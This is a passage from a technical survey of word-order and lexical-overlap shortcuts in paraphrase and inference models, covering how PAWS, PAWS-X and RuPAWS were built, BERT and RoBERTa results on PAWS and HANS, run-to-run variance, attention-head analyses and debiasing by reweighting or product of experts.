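Translation systems learn to preserve meaning, so most back-translations are paraphrases. Raters accepted 25,521 of 26,897, or 95 percent. *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (Zhang and Yang, 2019) describes this bias as the opposite of the one from swapping, which is why PAWS uses both methods. But the translation systems did badly on Quora questions, so only the Wikipedia part has back-translations.

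### Correction, ratings and balanced labels

Annotators first read each swapped sentence without seeing its source, and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". Five raters then judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' counts for the swapped pairs.

| | Quora | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
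| Swapped sentences sent to annotators | 16,280 | 50,000 |
| Accepted unchanged | 10,699 | 39,903 |
| Corrected | 3,626 | 7,387 |
| Rejected | 1,955 | 2,710 |
| Paraphrases, by majority vote | 4,693 | 5,725 |
| Non-paraphrases, by majority vote | 9,632 | 41,565 |
| Left after removing low-agreement pairs | 12,665 | 43,647 |

Individual raters agreed with the majority 92.0 percent of the time on Quora pairs and 94.7 percent on Wikipedia pairs. Five raters labeling pairs at random would agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time, so these figures are good but less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues then dropped every pair on which fewer than four raters agreed, and agreement rose to 95.8 and 97.5 percent. Some of that rise is automatic, because agreement on each remaining pair is at least 80 percent.

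Simply pooling the swaps and the back-translations would have given the Wikipedia part a new shortcut, because pairs with exactly the same words would mostly have been non-paraphrases and pairs with a word or two changed would mostly have been paraphrases. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of pair to make new ones. If A is a source sentence, B its swapped version and A′ a back-translation of A, the new pair is B and A′, and its label follows from the labels the raters had already given.

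| A and B | A and A′ | B and A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Paraphrase | Paraphrase |
| Not a paraphrase | Paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | Not a paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
| Not a paraphrase | Not a paraphrase | Unknown, left out |

The second row is the usual case, and it yields non-paraphrases that differ in wording as well as order. The same rules apply to back-translations of B, so swapped sentences also occur in paraphrase pairs, and a model cannot predict the label just from one sentence being slightly odd. The method seems to have worked, since Peng and colleagues found that mean Jaccard similarity in the finished Wikipedia part is almost the same for both labels. The drawback is that no rater judged the combined pairs directly.

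PAWS has 108,463 pairs, drawn from Quora and Wikipedia. The Quora part, PAWS-QQP, has 11,988 training pairs and 677 evaluation pairs, and 31.3 percent of them are paraphrases. The Wikipedia part, PAWS-Wiki, has 49,401 training pairs and 8,000 each for development and testing, and 44.2 percent of them are paraphrases. Another 30,397 Wikipedia pairs, made by word swapping, had no back-translated counterparts and serve as extra training data.

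### Results on Quora questions

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on QQP and PAWS-QQP. They then trained the models again on QQP plus the PAWS-QQP training pairs, which add only about 3 percent to QQP's size. Two of the models, DecAtt (Decomposable Attention) and ESIM, also appeared in the HANS experiments. BiLSTM processes each sentence in both directions, and DIIN compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other.

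| Model | QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| DecAtt | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

BERT's 33.5 percent is close to what a model would score by always answering "paraphrase", since about 31 percent of PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) predicts that a model relying heavily on overlap will answer this way.

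Two other groups got similar scores. BERT reached 32.2 percent in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) and 32.9 percent in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, which also gives F1 scores. The bag-of-words model in that paper had an accuracy of 28.2 percent and an F1 of 0.440, which is what always answering "paraphrase" would give if 191 of the 677 evaluation pairs were paraphrases. BERT's accuracy and its F1 of 0.427 imply that it answered "paraphrase" for about 169 of the 191 paraphrases (88 percent) and about 432 of the 486 non-paraphrases (89 percent), so its answers carried practically no information about the label.

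The same study compared BERT's score for each PAWS-QQP pair with its score for a question paired with itself. In 43 percent of the non-paraphrases, the swapped question scored higher than the exact copy. BERT trained on QQP evidently could barely distinguish a swapped question from an exact copy.

With 28 percent paraphrases in the evaluation set, a program that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 72 percent. Of the six models trained on both datasets, only DIIN and BERT beat that. Some of the others still improved on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which shows how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases. Random ranking scores about 28 percent. BERT's AUC rose from 35.1 to 83.1 percent with the extra training, and DecAtt's from 26.3 to 51.1 percent, while the bag-of-words model stayed at 27 percent. Zhang and Yang's announcement gives 83.1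 percent as BERT's accuracy, but the accuracy in the paper is 85.0 percent.

The bag-of-words model in these experiments also counted pairs of neighbouring words, so it captured some word order. It could detect that "bad person" had become "good person". But neighbouring words also change in paraphrases, and the model could not learn which changes matter, because it only compared the two sets of counts and accepted a sentence pair as a paraphrase if they were similar enough.

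BERT's accuracy on QQP was 90.5 percent with or without the PAWS pairs in its training data. This agrees with the HANS experiments, where adding counterexamples to the training data did not lower BERT's accuracy on MNLI. In both cases, the change in the model did not show up in its accuracy on the original benchmark.

### Results on Wikipedia sentences

Zhang and colleagues trained the models on PAWS-Wiki. They also tried training them first on about 656,000 extra unrated pairs, labeling every swap a non-paraphrase and every back-translation a paraphrase.

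| Model | Trained on rated pairs | Trained on unrated pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| DecAtt | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 67.2% | 81.9% |
| DecAtt with BiLSTM | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| BiLSTM | 71.1% | 80.8% |
| DIIN | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 91.9% |

About 55.8 percent of the pairs are non-paraphrases, so the bag-of-words model and DecAtt did about as well as always answering "not a paraphrase". More data did not help them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that DecAtt failed because it represents each word without its context. To test this, they gave it the BiLSTM's word representations, which depend on the surrounding words. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 points, and with the unrated pairs it came within about three points of BERT. The two versions of DecAtt differ only in how they represent words, so this is good evidence that sensitivity to word order improves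 accuracy on the dataset.

DIIN was right on 280 of the 687 test pairs that BERT got wrong, although DIIN has about 590,000 parameters and BERT has over 100 million. Both models missed the other 407 pairs, which probably include most of the mislabeled ones.

Peng and colleagues tested BERT on PAWS-Wiki without training it on the task, by turning each sentence into a single vector and comparing the two vectors in each pair. With the cutoff that gave the best F1, BERT rejected only 0.09 percent of the non-paraphrases. When they compared matching phrases, each made of a verb and the words that go with it, the figure rose to 26 percent. For SimCSE, a model designed to produce sentence vectors, it rose from 0.27 to 52 percent. These models' representations therefore contain some information about who did what, but averaging or condensing a whole sentence into one vector hides much of it.

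### How many pairs, and from which source

Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN and BERT on QQP plus different numbers of PAWS-QQP pairs to see how many examples a model needs. The AUC of both models rose from around 30 percent with no PAWS-QQP pairs to 74 percent with 6,000. The remaining 6,000 or so pairs added about 4 points for DIIN and 9 for BERT, and neither curve had levelled off.

"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" also reports results for DIIN trained on one part of PAWS and tested on the other. The next table gives AUC scores, for which random ranking would score about 28 percent on PAWS-QQP and 44 percent on PAWS-Wiki.

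| Training data | QQP | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP only | 95.2% | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP | 95.3% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 95.3% | 58.5% | 92.9% |
| QQP, PAWS-Wiki and extra Wikipedia swaps | 95.3% | 70.6% | 93.5% |
| QQP and both parts of PAWS | 95.1% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| All of the above | 95.3% | 89.9% | 93.8% |

Whether DIIN trained on questions and was tested on encyclopedia sentences or the reverse, it improved a little over half as much as when it trained and was tested on the same source. Some of what it learned about word order therefore applied to both sources. But the same swapping program made the non-paraphrases in both, so the experiment cannot show whether DIIN would detect other kinds of changes in meaning.

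### PAWS in other languages

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends the Wikipedia part of PAWS to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The team translated the English pairs instead of running the swapping program again because the program depends on good taggers and name finders, which not every language has. Professional translators produced 23,659 evaluation pairs, about 4,000 for each language, and a machine translation service translated the 49,401 training pairs. The translated pairs kept the labels of the English originals.

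The next table gives accuracy on the test sets. The bag-of-words model was trained on machine-translated pairs in the test language. One version of BERT was trained on English pairs alone, and another on pairs in all seven languages.

| Test language | Bag of words | BERT, English pairs only | BERT, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 51.7% | 85.2% | 90.8% |
| Spanish | 47.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
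| German | 50.2% | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 54.5% | 75.8% | 85.4% |
| Japanese | 55.1% | 70.5% | 83.1% |
| Korean | 56.7% | 71.7% | 83.9% |

About 55 percent of the test pairs are non-paraphrases, so the bag-of-words model again did no better than always answering "not a paraphrase." BERT trained only on English did much better in every language, so it learned more from the English swaps than English word patterns. Yang and colleagues suggest that scores were lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean because their translation service worked less well for these languages and because the languages differ more from English.

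Translation also changed the task. The translators saw each sentence separately, so they could translate the same name differently within a pair. In one Chinese pair, "Four Rivers" stays in English in one sentence and is translated into Chinese in the other. Here a model has to recognize that the two names refer to the same thing, which has nothing to do with word order.

Martynov, Krotova and colleagues built a Russian version, *RuPAWS* (2022). They removed PAWS pairs that looked garbled, such as one containing "I just turned 13 and I was I 5", and translated the rest by machine. Two native speakers then checked the text of the most promising 10,119 pairs and labelled them afresh. The team kept the 8,814 pairs for which both speakers found the text correct and chose the same label.

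RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, reached 85.0 percent accuracy on ParaPhraser, a set of news headlines, after training on it. The same model reached 39.1 percent on RuPAWS with an F1 of 0.562, a combination that is possible only if it recognized almost none of the non-paraphrases. Training on RuPAWS as well raised its accuracy there to 79.0 percent and barely changed its accuracy on ParaPhraser, at 84.6 percent.

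The pairs share fewer word forms in Russian than in English. Russian adjectives change their endings with their role in the sentence, so "good" and "bad" take different forms when they trade places. The Russian versions of "Can a good person become bad?" and "Can a bad person become good?" share four of eight distinct word forms, a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, compared with 1.0 in English. Before training on RuPAWS, RuBERT still gave the pair a 96 percent probability of being a paraphrase, so its mistake did not depend on the sentences having exactly the same words.

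Martynov and colleagues also sorted the test set's 932 non-paraphrases by type. Three quarters were name swaps, and the retrained RuBERT got 83 percent of these right. It got 72 percent of the adjective swaps right, and less than 65 percent of each rarer type, such as verb swaps. A good overall score on RuPAWS therefore largely reflects how well a model detects swapped names. The English original probably has a similar mix, because the swapping program needs two items with the same label, and these are often names.

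*La Leaderboard* (2025) includes a Catalan translation of PAWS among its tests of language models, and *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) uses Catalan, Spanish and Galician translations.

### Pairs that the design leaves out

Zhang and colleagues removed pairs with low rater agreement, which made up 12 percent of the rated Quora swaps and 8 percent of the Wikipedia ones. In one removed pair, the first question is why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swaps the centuries. Three of five raters called it a non-paraphrase, but difference is symmetric, so the swap arguably changes only the emphasis. The removed pairs therefore probably include many in which word order matters only a little, which leaves PAWS with mostly clear cases. This makes the labels more reliable, but a model could do well on PAWS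 and still handle borderline reorderings badly.

Yang and colleagues found that their best model got 32 of 2,000 test pairs wrong in all seven languages, and that some of these pairs were mislabeled. One of the mislabeled pairs is marked as a paraphrase, although Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in one sentence and Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the other. The 32 pairs are only 1.6 percent of the test set, so such errors cannot explain much of the gap between models.

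Annotators sometimes corrected a swapped sentence back into its source, which produced pairs of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues deleted these pairs from the evaluation sets but kept them in the training data (about 8 percent of it) because a model trained without them gave low similarity scores to identical sentences. So training on swaps can teach a model the opposite shortcut, treating sentences that share every word as different in meaning.

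In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, BERT trained only on QQP labeled 7.4 percent of PAWS-QQP questions as non-paraphrases of themselves. Training on both QQP and PAWS-QQP reduced this to 0.5 percent. Adding identical pairs to QQP, without any word-swapped pairs, removed the error, so the identical pairs in PAWS may be responsible for most of the improvement.

The largest limit of PAWS, a deliberate one, is that every pair has high overlap, so a score doesn't measure how well a model recognizes paraphrases that share few words. For *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, Nighojkar and Licato (2021) paid crowd workers to restate sentences in wording and structure as different as possible, with each version still implying the other. Models trained on existing paraphrase datasets did barely better than chance on these pairs.

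PAWS also has no pairs that are easy to reject. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on PAWS-Wiki alone, and the model misclassified only 15.2 percent of PAWS-X pairs. But when they tested it on sentence pairs from other tasks, chosen so that none were paraphrases, it labelled 37.0 percent of the SICK pairs as paraphrases, and 46.6 percent of those from STS, a dataset of sentences rated for similarity. The model had probably learned to reject only pairs containing something like a swap.

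Michail and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing the second sentence in some of the non-paraphrases with a random one. Replacing it in a quarter of them lowered the average error across ten test sets from 27.5 to 26.3 percent. With three quarters replaced, the average error rose to 36.8 percent, and the model accepted 79 percent of the SICK pairs as paraphrases. Random sentences share few words, so at that point overlap again predicted the label in most of the training data, and the model probably went back to using it.

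## What failure on a challenge set shows about a model

BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI and labeled most of the non-entailed pairs in HANS as entailments. People usually interpret such a result with an argument like this one:

1. The model scores well on the benchmark.
2. It fails on pairs where overlap points to the wrong label.
3. Therefore it relies on overlap.
4. Therefore the benchmark score overstates how well it handles meaning.

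The first two statements are measurements, usually of a single trained model, and repeating the training can change the results. The failure alone is not enough to support the two conclusions. Most of the evidence comes from BERT and similar models fine-tuned before 2025.

### Reliance and ability

A model that fails on "The doctor paid the actor" may be unable to represent who paid whom, or it may have that ability but have learned from its training data to answer by word overlap. The failure alone doesn't show which is true, because the model gives the same answers in both cases. More varied training data should help only if the model has the ability.

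Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether a model fails a challenge set because of its training data or because of a weakness in the model. They took a model trained on a benchmark, continued its training on a few challenge pairs, and tested it on new pairs from both datasets. If it does well on both, the original training data probably lacked something. If neither score changes, the problem is probably in the model itself. If the benchmark score falls, the two datasets conflict in some way.

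"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) reports what happens when models trained on MNLI are trained further on a few examples from the challenge sets by Naik and colleagues. On the set that adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90 percent of the gap between its accuracy on that set and on MNLI, with little loss on MNLI. On the set with misspelled words, further training closed little of the gap.

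Quick recovery is limited evidence of ability, because a model could learn to ignore the added phrase. In Liu and colleagues' test of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples. That is hardly enough to learn arithmetic, but three simple rules could score above 80 percent on the test. The HANS experiments that left some templates out of the training data are more demanding. In those, BERT learned some constructions but failed completely on passives.

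More recent evidence also shows models failing to act on information they have. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight language models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet the negation usually weakened their preference for the wrong answer, and switching off some attention modules largely restored the right preference. So the models did process the negation, but another mechanism outweighed it.

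### Measuring reliance with HEUR

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measure reliance with a score they call HEUR, short for "heuristic":

HEUR = accuracy on pairs that fit the heuristic − accuracy on pairs that do not

Suppose a test set has 100 entailed and 100 non-entailed pairs, all with full overlap. A model answers "entailment" for 95 of the entailed pairs and 80 of the non-entailed pairs. Its accuracy is 95 percent on the pairs that fit the heuristic and 20 percent on those that do not, so its HEUR, the difference between the two, is 75. A model that always answers "entailment" has a HEUR of 100.

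But a model that tosses a coin has a HEUR of about 0, the same as a model that gets everything right. Let e₁ be the share of entailed pairs that a model calls entailments, and e₀ the share of non-entailed pairs that it calls entailments. With equal numbers of both,

HEUR = e₁ + e₀ − 1

accuracy = (e₁ + 1 − e₀) / 2

HEUR depends on the sum of the two shares, which reflects how often the model answers "entailment" overall, while accuracy depends on their difference, which reflects how well the answers separate the two kinds of pair. A low HEUR is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is high. A negative HEUR means that the model leans towards non-entailment.

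### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of BERT and of two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They trained each model six times, varying the random seed and in most cases the learning rate, and reported medians. They tested each after one pass through the training data and again after six.

The experiments covered three tasks. For NLI, models were trained on MNLI and tested on the overlap part of HANS. For paraphrase, they were trained on QQP and tested on PAWS-QQP. The third task was to decide whether a passage answers a question. Its test set, ALSQA, was built for these experiments and has 365 questions, which crowd workers made by rewording existing questions to share most of their content words with the passage.

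The table gives some of the NLI results. The last column is the average of the two HANS scores before it.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HEUR | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 | 75% |
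| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 | 96% |

MNLI accuracy varies by less than six points across the table, while HEUR varies by almost 90. Five more passes raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy by 1.2 points on MNLI and by 67 points on the non-entailed HANS pairs. Someone who saw only the MNLI scores would have little reason to suspect the improvement on HANS.

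The improvement is real for RoBERTa, which still recognized nearly all the entailed pairs. BERT-base improved much less than the fall in its HEUR suggests. Its HEUR fell by 75 points, but its average accuracy on HANS rose only from 50 to 53 percent. After six passes, it labeled 62 percent of the entailed pairs as entailments, but also 56.5 percent of the non-entailed pairs. It had stopped following the heuristic without learning much about which pairs are entailed. In a smaller BERT with 11 million parameters, HEUR fell from 91 to 28 while average accuracy stayed at 49.5 percent.

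The other tasks gave weaker or different trends. On PAWS-QQP, ELECTRA-large did best after six passes, with 42 percent of the non-paraphrases right. Its overall accuracy was 56.6 percent, below the 72 percent from always answering "not a paraphrase". RoBERTa-large did no better than RoBERTa-base by HEUR after six passes (70.9 against 68.2). On ALSQA, larger ELECTRA models did much better and longer training hardly helped, but the ordinary test score also rose with size, from 73 percent for the small model to 91 percent for the large one.

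Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models' advantage comes from pre-training. They compared models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa-large's perplexity was 8 percent lower than RoBERTa-base's on the most predictable fifth of the sentences and 33 percent lower on the least predictable fifth. If larger models are better at rare material in general, they may also learn more from MNLI's few counterexamples. That would fit Tu and colleagues' finding that models fell close to chance on HANS when those counterexamples were removed, but the perplexity figures are only indirect support.

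### The same training a hundred times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT. The table gives the accuracy of these runs on MNLI and on the parts of HANS where the right answer is non-entailment.

| Test pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
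|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On MNLI the runs had similar overall scores, and two runs gave the same label to an average of 93 percent of the development pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526, some of which have doubtful labels.

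A result from a single training run may be due to chance. The BERT in the HANS paper got none of the subject-object swaps right, which suggests that BERT trained on MNLI ignores who did what. But another run of the same training got two thirds of them right. A similar claim about passives is safer, because no run scored above 4 percent on them. So whether a single result applies to BERT in general depends on the construction.

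Comparisons between methods are even less reliable. The standard deviation on the overlap pairs was 12 points. If two training methods were equally good and each varied this much, the gap between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points, so a 15-point gain from a new method would be weak evidence that it is better. Averaging over n runs reduces the standard error of each mean to 12/√n, about 7 points for three runs and 3 points for sixteen.

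McCoy and colleagues think that many different solutions fit the MNLI data about equally well, so small random differences in training determine which one a run reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* supports this with an analysis of the same 100 models, mixing the weights of two models in varying proportions and measuring each mixture's errors on MNLI. The mixtures made more errors than the original models when one model was good at the overlap pairs and the other was bad, but few extra errors when both were good or both were bad.

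The models fall into two groups. Models in the smaller group behave much as if word order did not matter, while those in the larger group tend to follow heuristics that require some grammar. BERTs trained on QQP also split into groups, and a model's group predicts its score on PAWS-QQP.

The same analysis suggests that longer training has limits. As training on QQP continued, some models near the boundary moved to the better group, but those well inside the worse group became more firmly settled there. Rajaee and colleagues also found little benefit from longer training. Extending fine-tuning on MNLI from 3 passes to 20 raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs of HANS only from 29.3 to 32.6 percent and left RoBERTa's at 48.2 percent. These figures cover all three heuristics, so they do not directly contradict Bandel and colleagues. They may also mean that most of the benefit comes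 in the first few passes.

Benchmark scores can vary more between training runs than they do on MNLI. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results for BERT-base and BERT-large, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on MRPC, a much smaller dataset than MNLI. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. On a small dataset, then, even the claim that a model does well on the benchmark may depend on the run.

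### The opposite error at low overlap

HANS and HEUR test only pairs with high overlap. At low overlap, BERT has the reverse bias, which Rajaee and colleagues measured on SNLI. It answers "non-entailment" too often, and so does RoBERTa. When the premise contained at least one but fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis words, RoBERTa got 96.0 percent of the non-entailments right and 68.6 percent of the entailments.

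A model that fails on low-overlap entailments may be relying on overlap, since low overlap goes with non-entailment in the training data. Such pairs may also need knowledge that the model lacks. When Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels, RoBERTa still did poorly on low-overlap entailments, which favors the second explanation, at least in part.

Rajaee and colleagues then tested whether three methods that reduce the error at full overlap also help with low-overlap entailments. The first was longer training, the second was further training on pairs that a bag-of-words model had failed to learn, and the third was product of experts, which reduces the influence of pairs that a weak model already labels confidently. All three raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, though they sometimes lowered it on the entailed ones. None helped much with the low-overlap entailments. This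 makes sense if the methods work partly by making the model answer "entailment" less often, because at low overlap it already does so too rarely.

The HANS scores fit that explanation. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 29.3 to 62.2 percent but lowered it on the entailed pairs from 98.5 to 71.6 percent. HEUR, the gap between these two accuracies, fell from 69 to 9 points, while overall accuracy on HANS rose by only 3 points and accuracy on MNLI fell by 4.

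Rajaee and colleagues asked whether the preference for "entailment" at full overlap comes from pre-training. They had BERT, without any fine-tuning, fill a blank between premise and hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It showed almost no preference, getting 57.5 percent of the entailed HANS pairs right and 53.1 percent of the others. After fine-tuning on 512 examples, it got 100 percent of the entailed pairs right and 0.1 percent of the others. They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning. However, BERT scored only 42 percent on MNLI before fine-tuning, so it may have shown little bias simply because its answers were close to guesses. Pre-training could still have made overlap an easy cue to pick up.

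### Editing the overlap out

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on overlap is to change the overlap in a pair, keep the label the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. *UNMASK* did this for BERT and RoBERTa in August 2026. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs to remove a given cue, a program checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked that the relation between the sentences had not changed. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label.

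Three of the cues were versions of lexical overlap, such as sharing more than two words or having a Jaccard similarity above 0.4. Removing them lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points on average, and the effect was significant for both models in all three runs. RoBERTa scored 74 percent on HANS in the same study, so a model can do fairly well on HANS and still respond to overlap.

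But the drop on this test may partly reflect trouble with synonyms rather than reliance on shared words. A rewrite that removes shared words has to express the same meaning in other words, and both models are worse at recognizing entailment in such pairs. *UNMASK* also notes that an edit can change more than the intended cue, and treats its figures as upper limits.

The same method shows that a model need not use every cue in its training data. BERT used three word combinations associated with contradiction, such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" in the hypothesis, while RoBERTa, trained on the same pairs, did not. The cue most strongly associated with a label in MNLI was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, but the test did not show that either model used it. Its average effect was about as large as that of some cues that passed the test, so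 the pattern may just be too rare to test well.

### Inside a fine-tuned model

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the parts of BERT that handle overlap, concentrating on attention heads, which let the representation of one word draw on other words. Their BERT, fine-tuned with five passes over MNLI, did unusually well on HANS, getting 86.7 percent of the subject-object swaps right.

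Researchers searched for smaller networks inside a model 12 times, with different random seeds, by disabling parts while keeping its answers as similar as possible. With half the parts disabled, the smaller networks all stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI. On HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4 to 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for the full model. With 70 percent disabled, they still scored 74 to 76 percent on ordinary test pairs but got almost none of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. The model can therefore keep most of its benchmark accuracy without the parts that help it do better on HANS.

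One possible explanation is that BERT contains separate networks, some that follow heuristics and some that use grammar. If so, disabling the heads that detect overlap should improve its score on HANS. Nine heads occurred in all of the smaller networks, and four of these linked words that appear in both sentences. Disabling them mostly lowered the score instead.

| Disabled | MNLI | Subject-object swaps |
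|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| The most important of the nine | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the rest of the network builds on these heads. This is plausible, because a model has to match the two mentions of "the doctor" before it can notice that the doctor has moved from subject to object. The model trained on QQP had eight such heads, five of them the same as in the MNLI model. Disabling the most important head lowered the QQP model's accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP from 14.8 to 3.3 percent.

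Comparing two sentences requires finding the words they share, so identifying a component that detects overlap does not show that a model relies on overlap as a shortcut, and removing that component can make the model worse. Other shortcuts may be easier to remove because they use information the task does not need, such as actors' names in film reviews. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, found attention heads that responded to these names and could reduce the names' effect by switching those heads off.

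The results for RoBERTa were similar but weaker. In GPT-2, disabling some of the shared heads raised accuracy on the "if" pairs and disabling others lowered it, perhaps because some of these heads favor contradiction. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion parameters or more may work differently. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening heads that track grammatical links in Gemma 3 1B, a small prompted model, raised its HANS accuracy only from 52.3 to 54.9 percent.

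### How far the conclusion reaches

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against using the failures of old systems to describe new ones. In a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analyzed pre-trained models, five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. A reader of such work can end up comparing the successes of current models with the weaknesses of earlier ones. BERT, for example, scored slightly below chance on a pronoun resolution test, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96 percent. The failure on HANS similarly did not carry over to RoBERTa-large, which got 96 percent of the overlap pairs right without any special training.

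Bowman also argues that absolute scores mean little on test sets made only of examples that some model got wrong, because that model must score zero on them however capable it is. This objection does not apply to HANS or PAWS, whose builders made the pairs by rule.

If a model fails on HANS across several runs but has good accuracy on the matching pairs, the failure supports the claim that models trained in this way answer "entailment" at full overlap whatever the word order. It is much less informative about how far the benchmark score is inflated. According to the HANS paper, only 0.55 percent of MNLI's training pairs are entailments with full overlap. If the test set has a similar mix, always answering "entailment" at full overlap can account for only about half a percentage point of BERT's 84 percent. Weaker uses of overlap may account for more, but HANS does not measure them. The failure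 is a good reason not to cite the 84 percent as evidence that BERT understands word order, but it is not a reason to expect a much lower score on new pairs like those in MNLI.

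## Training a model not to use overlap

If a model relies on overlap because its training data rewards it, one remedy is to keep the data but change how much the model learns from each pair. Most methods of this kind first train a weak model that can use little besides overlap, then make the main model learn less from the pairs the weak model gets right. Unlike adding HANS-like or PAWS pairs to the training set, this requires no new examples.

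### Discounting the pairs that overlap solves

Two groups published almost the same method a month apart in 2019. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gave its weak model five features of each MNLI pair. Three described overlap, such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, and two measured how close the remaining words were in meaning. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) compared three weak models, one of which used overlap features.

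Let b(y) be the probability that the weak model gives to label y, and p(y) the probability from the main model, usually BERT. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each pair by

weight = 1 − b(correct label)

Product of experts instead multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the loss from the result:

p̂(y) = p(y)·b(y) / Σ p(k)·b(k)

The weak model stays fixed throughout, and at test time the main model answers alone.

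Suppose there are two labels, and for some pair the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.6. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.54 for entailment and 0.04 for non-entailment, so p̂ for entailment is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of p̂ for the correct label.

| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss | Product-of-experts loss |
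|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Non-entailment | 0.92 | 0.82 | 2.67 |

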